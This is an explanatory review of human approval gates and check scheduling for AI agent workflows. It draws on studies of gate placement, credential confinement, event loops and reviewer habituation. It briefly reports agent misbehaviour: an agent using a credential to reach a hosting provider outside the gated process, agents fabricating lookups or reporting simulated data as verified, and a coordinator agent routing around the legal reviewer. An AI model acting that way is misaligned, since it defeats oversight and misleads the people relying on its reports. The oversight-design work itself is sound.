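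The reviewer at S2 sees the finished email and doesn't have to predict anything. The gate also catches mistakes unrelated to the agent, such as a price a colleague mistyped. But by then the other reactions have already gone ahead. The agent's developers may also lack the authority to make the mailing team build the gate and find someone to answer its requests.

Gating each effect separately can also lead to conflicting decisions. If the payment reviewer rejects the deposit and the mailing reviewer approves the email, the retailer advertises packs that the supplier may never deliver. Each gate should at least show its reviewer that both requests come from the same price change.

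A trigger gate is better when the reviewer can see in advance everything the approval will set off. When many teams' systems react independently, the reviewer usually can't, so effect gates are better for the irreversible effects the company knows about.

### A trigger gate in scientific computing

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger gate in use. Scientists use Studio to build and run workflows with AI agents. These workflows are large computations made up of many jobs on shared computers. The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. It must also ask before every workflow submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

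One approval can start many jobs. In a reanalysis of gravitational-wave data, a single launch ran 350 jobs. In another project, the agent was reconstructing the Event Horizon Telescope's images of the black hole M87, and two runs failed because some required software images were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the missing software images and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure.

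The trigger gate suits Studio because the workflow's definition lists the jobs that a submission will start. The retailer has no comparable list of what a catalogue write will set off. Studio also checks the configuration against the target computers before planning a run, so it can stop some faulty runs automatically. A bad run usually wastes computing time, which is a smaller problem than sending a false offer to ten thousand customers.

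Thareja and colleagues haven't put any type of state-changing action entirely on "autopilot", their term for letting the agent act without confirmation. They first want evidence that the agent can perform that type of action reliably without human correction, and when they wrote the paper they had not yet collected the user feedback that could provide it. Their evaluation consists of case studies, which show that the gate works as designed but don't measure how many bad submissions users stop.

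### Routes that appear later

Gates can lose coverage even if nobody changes them. Suppose the retailer's loyalty team subscribes to the "price changed" event and starts issuing vouchers whenever a price falls by more than half. The gates on S2 and S4 don't cover the vouchers. The agent's developers may not notice, because the catalogue publishes the same event as before. A gate after a3 would still stop the vouchers if the reviewer rejected the price, but a reviewer who didn't know about the vouchers might approve it.

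Scheduled jobs are harder to find because they don't subscribe to events. A newsletter program might read the catalogue every Friday and feature the largest price cuts. If the agent writes €17 on a Tuesday, the offer can reach customers on Friday even if the reviewer at S2 rejected the original email. The graph therefore needs arrows from each write to the event's subscribers and to every program that later reads the data.

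Retries can repeat an effect after a single approval. For example, the mailing system sends an approved email, but the confirmation gets lost and the software tries again. If the retry starts after the gate, customers receive a second copy that nobody approved. The usual remedy is to attach an identifier that lets the receiving system recognize and ignore a repeat. *Guarded Commits* derives this identifier from the approval record.

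An effect gate covers new routes more reliably if it sits at the interface that produces the effect. If all the retailer's bulk mail had to pass through one mail server that held each mailing for approval, the newsletter and any emailed vouchers would meet the same gate as S2. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, requires this kind of placement. Under its rule, no interface that can cause an outside effect may be reachable without a prior authorization decision, and a path that skips the decision breaks the rule even if the policy would have permitted the action. Security engineers call this principle complete mediation. However, the retailer's reviewers would also have to approve mail unrelated to the agent, unless the server could safely let some of it through.

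### Automations that trigger themselves

An automation's own output can set it off again. AWS's *Best practices for Amazon EventBridge event patterns* gives the example of a rule that detects a change to the permissions on a storage bucket and starts a program to correct them. The correction is another change to the permissions, so it triggers the rule again. AWS advises developers to write rules that match only the events they want. In a 2018 post on its security blog, AWS described a program that avoids a similar loop by making an object private only if it isn't private already.

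Loops are a particular problem for trigger gates. If a gate dominates an effect, every path to the effect crosses the gate at least once, but a loop can reach the effect again without returning to the gate. Suppose the retailer also has a program that lowers prices when stock is high. A reviewer approves a price after a3, and purchasing orders 300 packs. The program then writes a lower price to the catalogue, which publishes another event. Customers receive another email, and purchasing places another order. Each repetition starts after the trigger gate, so one approval could release any number of emails and deposits. Gates on S2 and S4 would require a new decision for each repetition.

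Some platforms restrict which automated actions can trigger others. GitHub Actions, for example, runs automated workflows when something in a software project changes, and gives each run a credential called GITHUB_TOKEN. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events that a run causes with this credential start no further runs. If a workflow uses it to label a problem report, other workflows that react to labels don't run, but they do if the same command uses a person's access token. A map of the chain therefore has to show which credential each action uses.

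Despite this rule, a workflow can use the credential to start another workflow through two event types meant for that purpose. It can also open a pull request (a proposed code change), but the resulting runs wait until someone with write access approves them. If the workflow instead uses an access token from a person or a GitHub App, those runs start without approval.

GitHub announced the approval step in June 2026. Previously, pull requests from its automation account couldn't start automatic checks at all. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) explains that people could therefore accidentally merge unchecked changes. The gate makes the checks available again without letting generated code automatically start workflows that may have access to sensitive information. In July, GitHub added another trigger gate, which holds potentially malicious runs in public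 projects until a collaborator approves them through a logged-in web session (TechRepublic, *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, 2026).

AWS limits the length of a loop instead. Its Lambda service runs a program whenever a certain event arrives. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, supported services attach a count to each event, and Lambda stops the program after about 16 runs in the same chain. This protection is on by default, and AWS (2026) announced in August that it now covers all its commercial regions.

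The limit controls runaway computing costs, but it's too loose for irreversible effects. If each repetition sends an email, customers may receive about 16 before the loop stops. The alert to the account's owner can take another three and a half hours. Lambda also can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, an AWS database, so a company can't assume a loop through its product catalogue would stop.

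### An agent that holds the credential

A credential can give an agent a route to an effect that no workflow diagram shows. For example, an agent that can use a token that authorizes payments can make a payment directly. The agent at PocketOS reached the hosting provider this way, so a gate in the company's own deployment process would not have stopped it. To find these routes, a designer has to list every credential the agent can reach and every effect each one permits.

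The remedy in *Guarded Commits* is credential confinement, which means that only the program that checks for a valid approval holds the credential for the effect. A company can enforce it in several ways, and can combine them:

- A trusted component issues a short-lived token for one specific action and its content, and gives it only to the checking program.
- Network rules prevent the agent from reaching the outside service except through a proxy that checks approvals.
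- The operating system isolates the agent's tools from the credential and lets them do no more than request the action.

Many current tools don't provide this separation. *Guarded Commits* points out that Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands that can access the user's credentials. In Pegasus AI Studio, agents also run with the user's credential for submitting jobs. This makes every job traceable to a person and stops the agent from exceeding that person's rights. But the credential would also let the agent submit a workflow without approval, so the gate depends on the permission settings in the agent's software.

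An automation must not be able to grant the approval either. In January 2022, GitHub (2022) introduced a setting that prevents Actions from approving pull requests. Without it, a user could have an automated workflow supply the required approval and then merge a change that no other person had reviewed. GitHub left these approvals enabled by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so administrators had to turn them off.

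### Checking the path that a run took

*Guarded Commits* checks approval coverage both in the plan and just before the irreversible action. The plan is a graph without loops that specifies, for each path to the action, the type of approval required and the gates that can provide it. One gate is enough if it dominates the action, meaning that every path to the action passes through it. If a contract change needs a lawyer's approval on one branch and a finance manager's on another, each branch needs its own gate, and the gates together must form a cut, meaning that every path to the action passes through at least one of them.

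Before the action runs, the checking program receives a record of the steps taken. Trusted software produces this record, so the language model can't invent a path. The steps have to match a path in the plan, and the approval has to be valid for that path. Approval on another branch doesn't count. The design also sets three conditions on the content and circumstances that an approval covers.

In a test on 999 artificial plans with 333 different branching structures, the plan checker accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. The faulty plans had a missing gate, a gate of the wrong type, or a gate that covered only some of the paths. This is good evidence that the algorithm was implemented correctly, but the task was fairly easy because each plan contained all the relevant paths. The checker can handle plans with retries only after they are rewritten as a finite series of steps.

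The test also reveals little about routes missing from the plan. The checking program can block an action that takes an unexpected route only if the action still has to pass through the program, so it can't block the retailer's vouchers, which the loyalty system issues without calling the program.

### Paths that miss the right reviewer

Even when every path has a gate, some may lead to a reviewer who can't recognize the problem. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied this with AI agents in a simulated company. A coordinating agent had to choose a legal, commercial or general reviewer for a software contract worth $180,000 a year, then send a summary of the review to an approval agent. One clause violated company policy by allowing the supplier's subcontractors to process data in any country, but only the legal reviewer could look up the policy. Because all the reviewers were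 AI agents, the experiment tests how work reaches a reviewer and doesn't show how carefully people review.

The coordinator bypassed the legal reviewer in 149 of 240 runs (62%). It relied on the reviewers' own claims about their abilities, and in most runs its instructions stressed a 12-hour deadline. The general reviewer received 57% of the contracts and detected the problem clause in 35% of those, while the legal reviewer detected it in 84% of the contracts it received. The researchers designed the situation to make bypassing attractive, so 62% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real companies. The rate ranged from 17% to 92% across models.

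The final approval agent stopped many of the remaining errors. In 39 runs, the summary it received no longer included the warning about the contract, yet the agent stopped 33 of those runs. This supports keeping a gate close to the effect even when an earlier reviewer has better information.

Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that it could sign a contract only with evidence of a substantive legal review of that same contract. In graph terms, the legal review now dominated the signature. In 20 new runs, the workflow signed none of the contracts and escalated all of them. This was correct because every contract in the retest was defective, but a workflow that never signed anything would have scored the same.

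## How often to check along a chain

Even when approval covers every route to an effect, the designer still has to decide how often a person should check the steps leading up to it. Each check takes the reviewer's time and holds up the run. But an error found after twenty steps is harder to trace than one found after two, and the agent has to redo all the work that depended on it.

### How small error rates add up

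If steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that a whole run is correct is the product of the steps' success rates. Small differences in those rates therefore make a large difference over a long run.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

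The multiplication assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Agents sometimes notice and fix their errors, so real runs can turn out better than the table shows. But agents don't fix every kind of error. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to the spread of a single false claim among cooperating agents and estimated a recovery rate of at most 2.5% per round.

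### The cycle of checking and redoing

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to place checks so that a person and an agent finish a task in the least time. They began by watching eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip or copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, most of them went through the same four stages:

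1. Confirm: the person compares the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if the result is wrong, they go through the history step by step until they find the first error.
3. Correct: they tell the agent what to do differently.
4. Redo: the agent repeats the faulty step and everything after it.

The model turns this cycle into an expected time. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let pₖ be the chance that step k is correct if everything before it was. Let C be the time to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, K the time to explain a correction and R the time to redo one step. The original model lets these times vary from step to step, but constant values make it easier to read:

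T(i, j) = C + P(i, j)·V(j) + Σ F(i, m)·[(m − i)·D + K + (j − m + 1)·R + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. P(i, j) is the chance that all steps from i + 1 to j are correct, which is the product of their success rates. F(i, m) is the chance that the first error occurs at step m, which is P(i, m − 1)·(1 − pₘ). V(i) is the shortest expected time from step i to the end, so it equals the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checks j.

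Confirming the result always takes the person time. If the result is right, the run continues from step j. If the first error was at step m, the person inspects m − i steps and explains the correction, and the agent resumes from the last correct step, m − 1, and redoes steps m to j.

The algorithm finds the best schedule by working backward from the last step, N. A check always follows step N, and nothing remains to be done after it, so V(N) = 0. The algorithm then finds the best next check from step N − 1, from N − 2, and so on back to the start. Each calculation reuses the results for later steps, so the algorithm doesn't have to list every possible schedule. Zhou and colleagues leave out K at this stage because every error needs a correction whatever the schedule.

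### A five-step example

Their example has five steps with success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. From step 4 the only possible next check is after step 5, so

V(4) = 1 + 0.15·(1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85 = 1.53.

V(4) appears on both sides because an error at step 5 sends the run back to step 4. Working backwards in this way gives the expected remaining time for each choice of next check:

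| Verified up to | Next check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| Step 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| Step 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| Step 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| Step 4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 5 and takes 7.51 units on average. Checking after every step takes 8.96, and checking only at the end takes 9.68. The first check comes early because the first two steps fail most often. If it reveals an error at step 2, the run returns to step 1 and the best next check moves to step 3.

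The paper's illustration of this example has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. That schedule would take 8.02 units under the paper's printed equation, so the illustration and the equation disagree slightly, but this doesn't affect the method.

When all steps are alike and errors are rare, a simpler formula comes close. With a check every n steps and an error rate of e per step, the cost per step is about C/n for confirming and e·n·(D + R)/2 for diagnosing and redoing, since an error lies on average halfway through the interval. The total is lowest at

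n = √(2C / (e·(D + R))).

In one of their simulations, Zhou and colleagues assumed that it takes 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo it. At an error rate of 9%, the formula gives a check about every 4 steps, and at 1%, about every 12. An agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs checks half as often. The full model behaves similarly. For a 16-step task, it places a check after nearly every step if the agent succeeds 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end if it succeeds 99% of the time.

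### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants tried both methods on three tasks: filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and cooking in the video game Overcooked (16 steps). The researchers simulated the agent and planted mistakes copied from real agents, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item, at the same point in both versions of a task.

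With intermediate checks, participants finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took with a check only at the end. They spent more time confirming, but 17% less time diagnosing and 22% less redoing. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because there was less to look at. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred checking at the end and 2 had no preference.

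The saving depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% for early errors and by 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. The paired comparison also included only runs with an error, because each participant saw just one error-free run. In a run without errors, an intermediate check only adds time, so the 13.54% saving overstates the average benefit for an agent that usually gets the task right.

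The paper's accuracy figures are out of date. It assumes success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, at which only about a third of runs would be free of errors, and justifies this with benchmark results for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The equation still works with newer figures but gives a lower number of checks. A company should estimate the rates from its own agent's logs.

The only alternative participants tried was also a single check at the end. In simulations with 5,000 runs per schedule, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with checks at random steps. Too few or too many random checks took longer, but the best number took almost as little time as the calculated schedule. So when all steps are equally reliable, most of the benefit comes from choosing the right number of checks. Their positions matter more when some steps fail much more often than others.

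### Inspection stations on production lines

Factories have faced a similar problem for much longer. A manufacturer that inspects only finished products needs few inspections, but each rejected item has already gone through every stage. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) reviews four decades of research on this trade-off, including 58 papers on inspection strategy.

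In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) considered both where to inspect and what share of items to inspect at each stage. Rejecting an item wastes everything the factory has spent on it so far, so late rejections are expensive. They showed that the cheapest plan inspects either every item or none at each stage. In *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, White (1966) found the same under certain conditions for lines where good items replace defective ones. Adulbhan (1968) explains in *Economic Design of Multistage Systems for Screening Inspection by Attributes* that this leaves 2ᴺ possible plans for N stages, which is more than a million for twenty stages. Lindsay and Bishop, and later White, searched these plans with the same kind of backward calculation that Zhou and colleagues use.

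The all-or-nothing result holds because the cost changes in proportion to the share of items inspected. Suppose a factory inspects a share x of the items at one stage. Each inspection costs a, a share e of the items is defective, and catching a defect saves b. Inspection then changes the cost per item by x·(a − e·b). If a is less than e·b, each inspection saves money, so the factory should inspect every item (x = 1), and if a is greater, it should inspect none (x = 0). The same reasoning applies to each stage in turn while the others stay fixed, so the factory can replace any partial inspection with all or nothing without raising the total cost.

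For approvals, this means that if a company can't tell an agent's writes apart, requiring approval for a random 30% of them is never the cheapest way to stop errors. If one review is worth its cost, so are the rest. In *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems*, Britney (1972) proved that the result also holds for branching production lines, which resemble event-driven chains more closely. The proof assumes quasi-concave costs, meaning that the cost within a range is never lower than at the cheaper end, as when inspections are cheaper in bulk.

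Human review may not meet this condition, because the cost per review can rise as people do more of them. Suppose the retailer has 200 similar price changes a day, and each review prevents an expected loss of €3. If every review costs €2, a person should review all 200. If the first 100 cost €2 each but the rest need overtime and cost €4 each, the retailer should have only 100 reviewed.

Partial checking also makes sense when an easily measured signal, such as the size of a price change, separates risky actions from safe ones. The all-or-nothing rule then applies within each group. A company that doesn't yet know its agent's error rate can also review a random sample to measure it, even if the review stops few errors.

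Fallible inspectors complicate the theory further. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, found that the best policy at a stage is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, but not always. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, distinguished inspectors with a known, constant error rate from erratic ones, whose performance varies. A person who approves requests between other tasks is probably closer to the erratic kind. Yet 32 of the 58 papers that Mandroli and colleagues classified assumed that inspectors never make mistakes.

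Zhou and colleagues make the same assumption, although participants in their first study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of those trials, they saw that the result was wrong but didn't find the step that caused it. If people miss errors, the equation understates how long a run takes, because the agent keeps working from a result that someone wrongly confirmed.

Some manufacturing rules for when to inspect don't depend on exact costs. *When to Inspect!* lists several from a 1994 review by Tang and Tang, including inspecting after steps that often produce defects, before expensive steps, and before steps that hide defects. The last rule is easy to overlook in software. Once the retailer's agent writes €17 to the catalogue, the price doesn't show the matching error behind it. A reviewer can spot that error much more easily before the write, while the supplier's line and the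 matched product are still side by side.

### Where errors enter and where they surface

A check saves the most work when it comes soon after an error, so the best schedule also depends on where agents go wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure and the point where the failure appeared. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the appearance of the failure was 67% of the run's length.

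Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often human annotators would have agreed with it. They did compare its results with existing human labels for the step that decided each failure. Claude placed the origin of the failure within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs. It placed the origin earlier in 37 runs, usually because the plan or an early list of facts already contained the mistake, and later in 11.

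An early median position for the first error doesn't prove that early steps are riskier. An agent with a 10% chance of error at each of 33 steps would also typically make its first error about a fifth of the way through, because only the first error is counted. The case for checking early holds either way, because later work builds on that error.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A human reviewer wouldn't always need special knowledge to find such a mistake, but the approval request would have to show them the contradictory evidence.

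The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the error. Often the next action changed but the mistaken belief behind it remained. This supports having the person find the first error before the agent redoes anything, as in Zhou and colleagues' cycle.

Errors seem to surface sooner in workflows with fixed steps. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, studied 307 failures in ten workflows built on Dify and Coze, two platforms where users connect steps in a diagram. Three human experts annotated the failures. In 68% of all failures, the failure appeared at the step that caused it. In 32%, it appeared at a different step, and in just over 10%, the two steps were more than 40% of the workflow apart.

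The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. One step in a workflow diagram can contain several model calls, which the other study would count separately. The workflow study also counted runs that crashed, and a crash is often visible at once. For a company with a fixed workflow, a check right after an error-prone step is likely to catch many failures. Over half of the causes of failure were in steps that used a language model or an agent, so those steps are the first to consider. An agent that chooses its own steps needs checks that cover steps further back.

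Both samples contain only failed runs, so they exclude runs that succeeded because an agent noticed and repaired an early error. Neither study can therefore show how often errors occur or how often agents correct them.

### When a step cannot be redone

Zhou and colleagues' equation assumes that redoing a step fixes everything. The factory models are a little more realistic. For example, *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (White, 1969) distinguishes repairable defects from those that force the factory to discard the item. But discarding the item still ends the problem, and the factory loses only what it has spent on it. The closest factory equivalent of an irreversible effect is a defective product that has reached a customer. This normally happens only after the last stage of production, whereas an agent may send an email halfway through a chain and then continue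 with other work.

Suppose step 4 in the five-step example sends an email that nobody can recall, and let L be the loss, in the same units of time, each time it sends a wrong one. The best schedule so far checks after steps 2 and 5, so an error at step 3 would go unnoticed until after the email had gone out. The check after step 5 could only start the redo.

Once L exceeds about 4.5 units, the best schedule checks the run after steps 1, 3 and 5, with the check after step 3 coming right before the email. A loss worth less than five confirmations is therefore enough to justify a gate there. Because a check is now required after step 3, the first check is more useful after step 1 than after step 2. The expected time, leaving out L, rises 4%, from 7.51 to 7.82 units.

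The check after step 3 can't detect mistakes the agent makes in step 4, such as choosing the wrong recipients, so 15% of the emails in the example would still be wrong. The remedy is to split step 4 into preparing the email and sending it and, following the pivot rule, have a person approve the finished email in between.

As agents become more reliable, companies can drop most checks on reversible work, but whether to keep a gate before an irreversible effect depends on the size of the possible loss as well as the error rate. At an error rate of 1% per step, the time-saving formula gave an interval of about 12 steps between checks. After 12 unchecked steps, there is still an 11% chance that something is wrong. That risk hardly matters for a website update that the retailer can undo in a minute, but it is far too high for a deposit of several thousand euros.

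Wang and colleagues' data can't test this directly, because in 92 of the 95 runs no action changed a shared or outside system. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in their model and suggest that future versions include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

### Approving the plan

The earliest possible check is to approve the agent's plan before it does anything, and the evidence on early errors seems to favour this. In 56 of the 95 failed runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so returning the agent to an earlier state would only have repeated the fault. In 10 runs, a managing agent had passed a garbled or altered task to the others. A person who compared the plan with the original request could have noticed the error before any work had started, when very little would have been lost.

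But other faults arise after the initial plan. Of the 95 faults, 34 arose while an agent was carrying out an action and 10 when it interpreted a result. A quarter of the 95 were fabrications, such as a false claim to have looked something up. The retailer's cartridge error belongs with the faults that arise after planning, because the plan would look the same whether or not the agent matched the products correctly.

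Zhou and colleagues' model assumes the starting point is correct, so it can't be used to judge whether plan approval is worthwhile. Adding the plan to the five-step example as an extra step gives a rough answer. If reading the plan takes as long as any other confirmation, and rewriting it takes as long as redoing any other step, approving it first saves time only if more than about a third of plans are wrong. If fewer are wrong, it is quicker to check the plan and the first action together, after that action. The threshold would be lower if the first action took a long time, and a plan that begins with an irreversible action needs approval however good the agent's plans usually are.

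This calculation favors plan approval in one respect, because it assumes that a reviewer recognizes every bad plan. A plan describes only what the agent intends to do, so the reviewer has to imagine the results, including how other systems will react.

None of these studies tested plan approval with real reviewers. The evidence so far suggests that it is most useful for long tasks with ambiguous instructions, where a misunderstanding would waste hours of work. It is also stronger when the software can run only what the person approved, as when a scientist submits a workflow whose definition lists every job. Approval offers less protection if the agent can change its plan afterward. Making a new plan was one of the most common responses to trouble in the failed runs, so such an agent may reach an irreversible step while following a plan that nobody has seen.

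## How many approvals a person can give with care

An approval gate prevents a harmful effect only if the reviewer notices that something is wrong, and reviewers are less likely to notice as requests pile up. The designer therefore has to decide which actions are worth reviewing and estimate how many one person can review before approving becomes a habit.

### When a single review pays

For a single action, the designer compares the cost of a review with the errors it prevents. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for people who check figures that software has read from invoices and bank statements, but it applies equally well to an agent's actions. Let q be the probability that the action is right, L the loss if a wrong one goes through, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the action is still wrong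 after the review. (In the earlier comparison with undo windows, c and r stood for other quantities.) Letting the action through costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when

q < 1 − r − c/L.

Suppose the retailer's agent gets 98% of website prices right and a wrong price costs €150. A review takes about two minutes of an employee's time, which costs €2. Without reviews, errors cost €3 per price on average.

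| Catch rate | r | Review pays if q is below | Cost with review | Cost without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.002 | 98.5% | €2.30 | €3.00 |
| 60% | 0.008 | 97.9% | €3.20 | €3.00 |

A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors saves the retailer 70 cents per price, while one who catches 60% costs it 20 cents. The break-even catch rate is two thirds. If k is the catch rate, then r = (1 − q)(1 − k), and the rule simplifies to k(1 − q)L > c, which means a review pays when the errors it prevents would cost more than the review does.

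Even mediocre reviewing is worthwhile when errors are expensive. If a wrong deposit costs €5,000 and the agent gets 2% of deposits wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors prevents an average loss of €60 with each €2 review. Reviewing would save money unless the agent got more than 99.93% of deposits right.

Few companies could show that their agent is that reliable. Lonkar calculates that a company needs about 2,995 results without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. It needs more if the cases resemble one another, as invoices from the same supplier do. The company also needs to measure the catch rate, and Lonkar proposes recording how often reviewers accept errors and how often they change correct results. The formula leaves out those wrong changes, which make reviewing less worthwhile.

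### Each review delays the others

The rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, but while a reviewer reads one request, the others wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI output. If requests arrive at random times, the average wait before a review begins is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) · (1 + v)/2 · s,

where s is the average time a request takes, ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that requests take up, and v measures how much their lengths vary (the variance divided by the square of the mean). The first factor matters most, because it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

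In this example, one reviewer works an eight-hour day and spends an average of two minutes on each request, with v = 1. The waits are long-run averages, assuming any backlog carries over to the next day.

| Requests a day | Share of the day taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.5% | 17 seconds |
| 120 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 200 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 230 | 96% | 46 minutes |

The retailer would need 30 reviews a day with approval gates on the emails and the deposit, or 200 with a gate after the price calculation. At 200 reviews a day, a 15% rise in volume more than quadruples the wait, and at 240 or more the reviewer never catches up. Long waits could be expensive for requests with a deadline, such as a supplier order that the retailer can cancel for only two hours.

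At 200 requests a day, one additional request waits ten minutes and adds about an hour to the combined waiting time of the others. If each hour of delay costs the retailer €1, the total cost of that review is a little over €3. Reviewing a website price is then no longer worth the cost, even with a 90% catch rate.

Bartolucci and Vivo derive the general form of this effect. They assume that a reviewer first glances at a draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. Let K be the loss from a missed error, κ the reviewer's skill (the rate at which further checking removes the remaining risk) and θ the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. At the start, checking prevents losses at a rate of κKπ an hour and costs θ an hour. It is therefore worth starting only if

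π > θ/(κK).

Above that threshold, the reviewer should continue until further checking costs more than it prevents, so riskier drafts get more time.

In a worked example, κ and K are both 2. When most drafts carry a moderate risk, θ is 0.426 and the threshold for checking a draft is 0.106. When risky drafts become more common, checking takes longer and the queue grows, which raises θ to 1.316 and the threshold to 0.329. A draft with a 30% chance of being wrong would then go unchecked, though it would have been checked before and the reviewers are busy only 62% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that even a conscientious reviewer who wants to keep work moving may skip more checks just when more drafts are wrong.

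The effect is weaker where errors do more harm. If a missed error did a hundred times as much harm and congestion stayed the same, the threshold in the busier situation would be 0.3%. A company can also lower the threshold by adding reviewers or giving the agent less to do.

Missed errors can lengthen the queue further when they come back to the same team as repair work. In another of the paper's examples, a task takes an hour by hand and checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that the check misses and the team has to repair later. The average time per task, including repairs, falls to 51 minutes. Waiting times still get longer unless the manual work would have kept the team busy more than 76% of the time, because the occasional long repair delays other requests.

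### Signs that scrutiny falls with experience

The best long-term data on approvals come from software projects, where an agent submits a pull request and a person approves it, asks for changes or only comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

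The agents may simply have improved. All four agents in the main comparison received updates during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues looked for evidence against this explanation:

- The typical pull request did not get smaller, so easier reviews probably don't explain the rise.
- Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. Improvement in the agents should show up in the date. However, each person's experience grows as time passes, so it is hard to separate the two.
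- Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers therefore weren't becoming more lenient in general, but this is also what one would expect if the agents had improved.
- Comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. Yu and colleagues consider this a sign of less careful inspection, although good code also gives a reviewer less to comment on.

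They conclude that habituation fits best, but acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. People approved more and wrote less as they gained experience, but the data don't show whether they missed more errors. To find out, a researcher would have to track defects in the approved code or plant known faults at a constant rate throughout the period.

A third possible explanation is that reviewers had a growing backlog, which might reasonably lead them to spend less time on each request. The median time between a pull request's arrival and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second.

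### What people do with permission requests

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, such as before running a command, and these requests are far more frequent than pull requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% looked more closely when the risk was higher, as with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

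People who are careful with one kind of check aren't necessarily careful with others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running a destructive command or reading secret files. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were also more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A company therefore can't expect warnings about risk to make its reviewers careful.

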